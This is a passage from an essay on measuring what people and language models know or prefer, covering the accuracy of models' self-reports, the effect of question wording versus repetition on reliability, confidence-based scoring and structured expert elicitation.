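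The accurate reporters had an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Layer 38 was the most important layer for reporting in both groups. It was also the most important for choosing in the accurate reporters, but in the inaccurate ones that was layer 49. The accurate models had apparently come to use some of the same mechanisms to make a choice and to describe it, as we would expect if the preference caused the report.

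The two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score does not show that a particular model's reports are wrong. All the accurate reporters were built on the 3,000-step model and all the inaccurate ones on the 1,000-step model, so the signature might partly reflect the longer training. A preference made of five numbers is also much simpler than most of what people ask chatbots to report about themselves.

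### Who is reporting?

If a chatbot says "I prefer quiet machines", "I" could refer to the model, the instance or a character. The model can have a lasting tendency to choose quiet machines, but it can't become happier during a conversation, because its weights are fixed. A report of a passing mood makes more sense if it is about Beckmann and Butlin's virtual instance, or the similar entity that Chalmers describes. On the role-play view of Shanahan and colleagues, "I" refers to a character that the model is playing.

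The hidden preferences in the experiment belonged to characters such as Gregor Samsa, and the model's weights had acquired a tendency to choose as those characters would. But the instance that described the preferences had not made the choices, which took place in other conversations. It was like a woman who accurately describes her identical twin's taste in washing machines, perhaps because she shares it, without remembering any of her twin's decisions.

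Different evidence would therefore support each reading. If a report is about the weights, other conversations should show the same tendency. If it is about the instance, researchers need to measure that instance's state at the time of the report, as Martorell and Bianchi tried to do. If it is about a character, it can be correct by fitting the rest of the story, as a line in a novel can.

When models rate their own states, they may also fail to distinguish those states from the user's. Martorell and Bianchi asked models to rate the user as well, and those that rated themselves higher on a state tended to rate the user higher on it. Depending on the state, the association was 0.27 to 0.38, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 between self-ratings and ratings of "the assistant". Much of what looks like a model's own mood may be the general mood of the conversation.

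### Agreement across prompts

If a model describes itself the same way in many separate conversations, however the question is worded, we can be fairly confident that the description did not come from a random draw or an oddly worded question. The weights must contain a stable tendency to give that description, but the tendency might be only a habit of speech.

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer every question about its feelings by saying that it has none. The model will then say so 99% of the time whether or not it has the state in question. By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds that it has no such state by

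Pr(it says so if it has no such state) ÷ Pr(it says so if it does) = 0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1.

A hundred matching answers do not change the odds. The same is true if the developer trains the model to say it is content.

Models' descriptions of their choices can also be accurate without such training. Atkinson and colleagues found that most of their models described their choices better than chance before learning any of the characters' preferences. They suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. A model may choose the quieter hotel because people generally like quiet, and give quiet as its reason because of that same general preference. Similarly, the women who read the job application agreed with people who had never seen it.

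A model's reports about its states can be informative even if it was trained to make them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* shows that a model can be trained to name the pain state without error, even though it hardly ever mentioned the state otherwise. Children also learn the word "pain" from other people, and they can still use it to report a real toothache. A trained report carries information if it changes when the state changes, which can't be tested by repeating the question while the state stays the same.

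## What one conversation can show, and how to question better

One correct answer can be strong evidence of knowledge, provided the answer is hard to guess and the question did not give it away. Suppose one person in ten at an office knows a colleague's birthday, and those who know it give it correctly 90% of the time. Everyone else picks a date at random. The probability that someone who answers correctly knew the birthday is then

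(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1/365) ≈ 0.97.

If the question were only whether the birthday falls in the first or second half of the year, guessers would be right half the time and the probability would be 0.17.

Even giving the exact date shows only that the person can recall it under the conditions in which they were asked, including the wording, the setting and whatever came up earlier in the conversation. Jack could place Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H, but only when someone gave him her name.

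### Failures and confident errors

A failure is usually weaker evidence than a success, because a question can fail to bring out knowledge for many reasons. In an extreme case from *WMIP* (2026), which tests how well models keep track of a changing state, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 30 with the original wording and 27 out of 30 with a more casual one. Every answer to the original wording broke off before the end. Anyone who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

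The direction of a question also affects recall. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, answering without reasoning, recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the source text, but 74% when the question reversed that order. When the researchers offered a choice of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Obscure facts were also difficult to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages in the test, but could directly recall only 63% of them.

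A failure is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks a fact when the question more reliably brings out facts the model has stored. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having stored a fact and always fails if it hasn't. A failure lowers that chance to about 5% if the question brings out stored facts 95% of the time, but only to 27% if it does so 63% of the time.

A confident error does not establish a settled false belief either, as Graham's repeated surveys showed for people. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared models' results on a benchmark's own wording of each question with their results on equivalent wordings. In a typical model, the benchmark's wording gave the opposite result to most of the wordings on 15.3% of questions in TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 11.3% in MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Some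 of the recorded errors were on questions that the model usually got right.

### Agreement and truth

Asking a question again can expose an unstable answer, but a wrong answer may stay the same each time. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied two Qwen3 models that can each use the same weights to answer with or without written reasoning. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode, and Althoubi calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical.

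Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. On a set of maths problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% of the time without it. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, so agreement between answers can still be good evidence that they are correct. But when a reasoning model makes a mistake, asking it again is less likely to reveal it.

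Comparing models by their consistency can be misleading. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), among models with similar benchmark scores, those that applied medical concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would be.

### Ten repeats or ten wordings

Suppose a researcher asks a language model how likely each of several hundred claims is to be true, always in a new conversation. The answers vary for three reasons. Half of the variance (0.5) comes from real differences in how likely the model takes the claims to be, 0.3 comes from the wording, which raises the answer for some claims and lowers it for others, and 0.2 comes from chance. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from the real differences. If the researcher averages *n* answers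 per claim, spread evenly over *w* wordings, then

reliability = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3/*w* + 0.2/*n*).

| Answers per claim | All in one wording | Each in a different wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

Repeating one wording gains little because the wording shifts all the answers about a claim in the same direction. Ten repeats cut the chance variance from 0.2 to 0.02 but leave the 0.3 from wording unchanged. Even endless repeats would not raise the reliability above 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, and two different wordings already do better.

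Repeating a question in the same wording can also make the answers look much more reliable than they are. In this example, two such runs would have a correlation of 0.8, because they share the effect of the wording as well as the real differences.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a fuller example with simulated data, in which three language models rate 120 requests written by learners of English. Repeated ratings from the same model and wording agreed closely (typically 0.93 on a standard measure). But a single rating had a reliability of only 0.74 as a guide to the ratings that other suitable models and wordings would produce. Repeating the same model and wording five times raised this to 0.78, while using four wordings once each raised it to 0.84. Using two wordings with each of two models, also four ratings in total, gave 0.88.

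Kishore had built a preference for longer requests into all three simulated models, but none of the reliability figures or usual measures of agreement with human raters revealed it. If an error appears with every wording, varying the wording won't remove it.

Tests on real models support the advice to vary the wording, though the benefit depends on the task. Faghih and colleagues asked four models each question in seven wordings, five times per wording. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Changing the wording produced more disagreement than repeating it in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

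In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that wording had a much smaller effect on overall scores. It accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in estimates of average accuracy on MMLU, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. In a safety test, which model judged the answers mattered far more than the wording. Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot study to find the main source of variation before paying for more questions.

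### Why real questions gain less than the formula predicts

If several questions measure the same thing equally well and their errors are unrelated, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of their average. With *k* questions, each with reliability *r*, it is

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With ten questions and *r* = 0.5, this gives 0.91, as in the table. In practice, averages are often less reliable than the formula predicts. In panel surveys of policy opinions, the correlation between waves was 0.43 for a single question. For an average of four questions, the formula predicts (4 × 0.43) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.43) = 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.61.

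One likely reason is that questions about taxes, jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities partly measure different opinions. Averaging them cancels some of the error, but it also dilutes stable opinions that people hold on only one of the issues. Suppose that, of the 0.43, a general political outlook accounts for 0.154 and stable opinions on the particular issue for 0.276. The remaining 0.57 is error. The average of four questions then has a correlation between waves of

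(0.154 + 0.276/4) ÷ (0.154 + 0.276/4 + 0.57/4) ≈ 0.61.

The errors may also be related. Someone who has just had a large tax bill may lean to the right on all four questions that day, and averaging won't remove a shift that affects every answer. Shared error would produce the same 0.61 if it made up about 0.18 of the variance. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by comparing answers within one interview. Shared error implies a correlation of about 0.61 between answers on different issues, while the other explanation implies about 0.15.

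*The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) used multiple questions to measure how stable people's preferences are. But an average of answers can be stable because of a general outlook, even if people have no stable opinion on health insurance. An interviewer who wants to know what people think about health insurance should ask several questions about it.

### Methods that change the answers

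Questioners can also try to improve the answers they get rather than collect more of them. Graham tested a short training exercise and a betting task. *A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) tested a scoring method based on confidence. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* reports how experts' estimates of the effects of land use on African wildlife changed after a discussion. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* examined whether giving an early account helped witnesses later. These studies measured different outcomes, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

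| Method | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in using a certainty scale | Brief instructions only | Correlation between two surveys for false beliefs: 0.205 instead of 0.149 |
| Counting only completely confident correct answers | Ordinary multiple choice | Internal consistency: 0.81 instead of 0.64–0.75 |
| Experts' estimates after a discussion | The same experts beforehand | Less disagreement on 85% of scores for vertebrates and 88% for plants |
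| Bets on an earlier wrong answer about science | Stated probabilities | Average probability: 0.54 instead of 0.57 |
| Giving an early account to a chatbot or a person | No early account | Details recalled later: 51% or 47% instead of 34% |

Graham's exercise took most people 60 to 90 seconds. It consisted of four short stories about people who had to say whether the average price of petrol in the United States was above or below $2 a gallon. One lived in the city, had no car and had no idea. Respondents chose how sure that person should be, then learned that the best answer was 50%, the same as for a coin toss. Someone who had recently learned the national price should be 99% sure, and someone who knew only the local prices should be 70% sure. Someone who had stopped driving long ago but knew that prices had gone up should be 55% sure.

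The exercise raised the stability of false beliefs by nearly 40%, and Graham chose at random who took it, so the improvement is unlikely to reflect differences between the groups. It did not help people get more answers right, and the correlation remained low. If we treat the correlation as a reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that the exercise improved it about as much as asking one and a half comparable questions instead of one. Even after the exercise, a researcher would need about 12 such questions to reach a reliability of 0.75. Still, the improvement is easy to make, and an interviewer could get some of the same benefit by explaining beforehand what "fairly sure" should mean.

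### Scoring by confidence

Shen and colleagues asked Americans about nine political facts, such as where Barack Obama was born. Some respondents chose between answers, while others rated a statement from 0 ("definitely false") to 10 ("definitely true"). The researchers counted those who used the scale as knowing the fact only if they chose the correct end of it.

The confidence-based scores were more consistent and also correlated more strongly on average with education, political interest and political participation, at 0.35 instead of 0.11–0.30. People did better by 10 percentage points when the right answer suited their party, compared with 22 in the best multiple-choice version.

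Some of the extra consistency may come from how people use scales. A cautious person who never chooses 0 or 10 will score badly on all nine questions, however much they know, so the questions will appear to measure the same thing well. A strict rule can also discard real knowledge. In a second survey, an answer counted as correct only if the person gave the right option a 10 and every wrong option a 0. Under this rule, the share counted as correct on a question about an executive order by Donald Trump fell from about 80% to under 10%.

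An interviewer can avoid this loss by asking how sure the person is and recording hesitant correct answers separately from both knowledge and ignorance. Allowing people to say "don't know" also seems to help. When Shen and colleagues added that option to the multiple-choice questions and discouraged guessing, the gap between the parties fell from 38 to 21 percentage points.

### Experts and real cases

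Structured methods for questioning experts are designed to record each expert's opinion before the others can influence it. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a procedure in which each expert gives a best estimate with an upper and lower limit. The group then discusses the results, the experts revise their own estimates, and the organisers combine them.

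The wildlife experts disagreed less after their discussion, perhaps because it cleared up differences in how they understood the questions. But people can also talk one another into the same mistake, so agreeing more is not evidence of accuracy. Tests with a known outcome are more informative. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, the procedure has helped groups predict accurately which research findings will hold up when other scientists repeat the work.

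Experts may also say more when they have specific cases to consider, which is the idea behind ripple-down rules. In *Beyond the Repertory Grid*, Bradshaw, Ford and colleagues (1993) recommend presenting three cases and asking how two of them are alike but differ from the third. A physician comparing heart conditions might say that a normal heart and one with cardiomyopathy show no "blue finger", while a heart with a poor blood supply does. The expert then rates every case on that feature, which produces a grid. In one project, the expert did not mention the blue finger, the key diagnostic sign, until he had completed a grid.

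Bradshaw and colleagues say that asking for distinctions this way usually produces more interesting terms than an unstructured interview, and that comparing three cases produces more general terms than comparing two. They base this on experience and do not report a controlled comparison. By the time he finished the grid, the expert had also had more time to think about the problem.

Interviewers can ask about unusual cases or ordinary ones. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* contrasts asking experts to recall a critical incident with asking them to think about a normal situation. Its researchers used charts of everyday anaesthesia work based on earlier observations. Recalling an incident may bring out rare knowledge, but it relies on the expert's memory of the event. With a prepared case, the interviewer can give several experts the same material.

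Training based on such interviews seems to work. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* reviews five studies without a control group, and trainees' knowledge of procedures improved in all five. However, trainees would probably have learned something from any reasonable course, so these results do not show that the interviews captured the experts' knowledge better than simpler questions would have.

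### Words and decisions

A decision can test whether someone is prepared to act on an answer. In one of Graham's follow-up surveys, people both stated probabilities and chose between bets. The bets gave a lower probability for their earlier answers than the one they stated, whether those answers were right or wrong. On politically controversial questions, the average was 0.79 when stated and 0.74 with bets for right answers, and 0.64 and 0.59 for wrong ones. The gap between right and wrong answers was the same with either method, so the bets added little to the comparison.

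Together with Smolin and Wilder's results for the best language models, this suggests that an interviewer with little time can start by asking for a probability.

But a bet in a survey is still an answer to a question, and the person knows a researcher is recording it. Juliet might bet heavily that the races are equally intelligent and still overlook the best black applicant. To find out whether a belief guides someone's conduct, an observer needs to see decisions that the person does not regard as a test of it.

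### New conversations and follow-up questions

Asking again in new conversations is the better way to test whether a model's answer is stable, but people remember earlier interviews. The witnesses who had given an early account recalled more in the later interview, so their later answers partly reflected the first interview. An early account therefore helps the police, who want as many details as possible, but makes it harder for a researcher to learn what the witness would have remembered without it.

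Follow-up questions are better than repeated questions for finding out what an answer means. Asking Shaw and Gaines's experts for the same ratings ten times would not have shown that two of them meant different things by "model".

The order of follow-ups matters because each one adds information. An open question should come first, before anything has given the answer away. If it fails, offering a choice of answers may reveal something that the person or model can recognise but not produce, like the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found with probes. Challenges should come last, because any later answer may be a response to the challenge. With a language model, the questioner can also try each kind of follow-up in a separate conversation.

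Changing the task or the direction of the question may be more useful than changing a few words. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between questions that closely followed the source text and more natural versions, but reversing the question made recall harder. Individual answers can change even when the average doesn't, but a questioner with time for only two versions is probably better off making them very different.

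### When one score hides too much

Some differences between wordings and settings may reflect what a person knows, but averaging treats them all as error. Suppose a nurse always gives the right dose on the ward, where the patient and the equipment are in view, but always gets it wrong in a written test. An average of 50% describes neither performance, and adding more settings would only make the misleading average more precise.

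Whether a difference counts as error depends on what the questioner wants to know. In the example with several hundred claims, ten repeats of one wording had a reliability of 0.61 as a measure of how likely the model takes each claim to be in general. As a measure of how the model responds to that particular wording, their reliability is

(0.5 + 0.3) ÷ (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.02) ≈ 0.98.

The same data can be much more reliable for one purpose than for another. Kishore makes a similar distinction between using three models as examples of language models in general and being interested only in those three. The simulated ratings, averaged over four wordings and all three models, had a reliability of 0.93 for the first purpose and 0.98 for the second.

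Faghih and colleagues suggest reporting a profile of how often a model succeeds on each question across different wordings. Suppose one model always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and always fails on the rest, while another has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every question. Both average 60%. With five wordings of each question, the first model gets all five right on 60% of the questions and none on the others. The second gets at least one right on 99% of the questions (1 − 0.4⁵), but all five on only 8% (0.6⁵).

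The second model is better for someone who can check the answers and try again, while the first is better for someone who needs the right answer every time. In about half of 118 pairs of real models with nearly equal averages, the better model depended on which of these two standards was used. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had averages within 0.1 percentage points of each other, but Llama 3 was 10 points better at answering a question correctly in all five wordings and 9.3 points worse at answering it correctly in at least one.

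A profile is not always more useful than a single score. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan point out in *Decomposing Public Opinion* that if people have no stable preferences on political issues, there is no point arguing over whether a single position can summarise them. A profile would be no more informative, because it would record chance answers that the next interview would not repeat. A single score is enough when the settings make little difference, or when future questions will come from the same mix of settings and only the overall success rate matters.

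The questioner has to repeat the question within each setting to find out whether differences between settings are real. Asking five wordings twice each, instead of ten wordings once, lowers the reliability of the average in the example only from 0.91 to 0.86, and it shows which differences recur. If the nurse is right both times on the ward and wrong both times on paper, the questioner should report the two results separately, though this pattern would appear one time in 16 if each answer were a coin toss. A few more trials with the same pattern in each setting would make chance a much less likely explanation.
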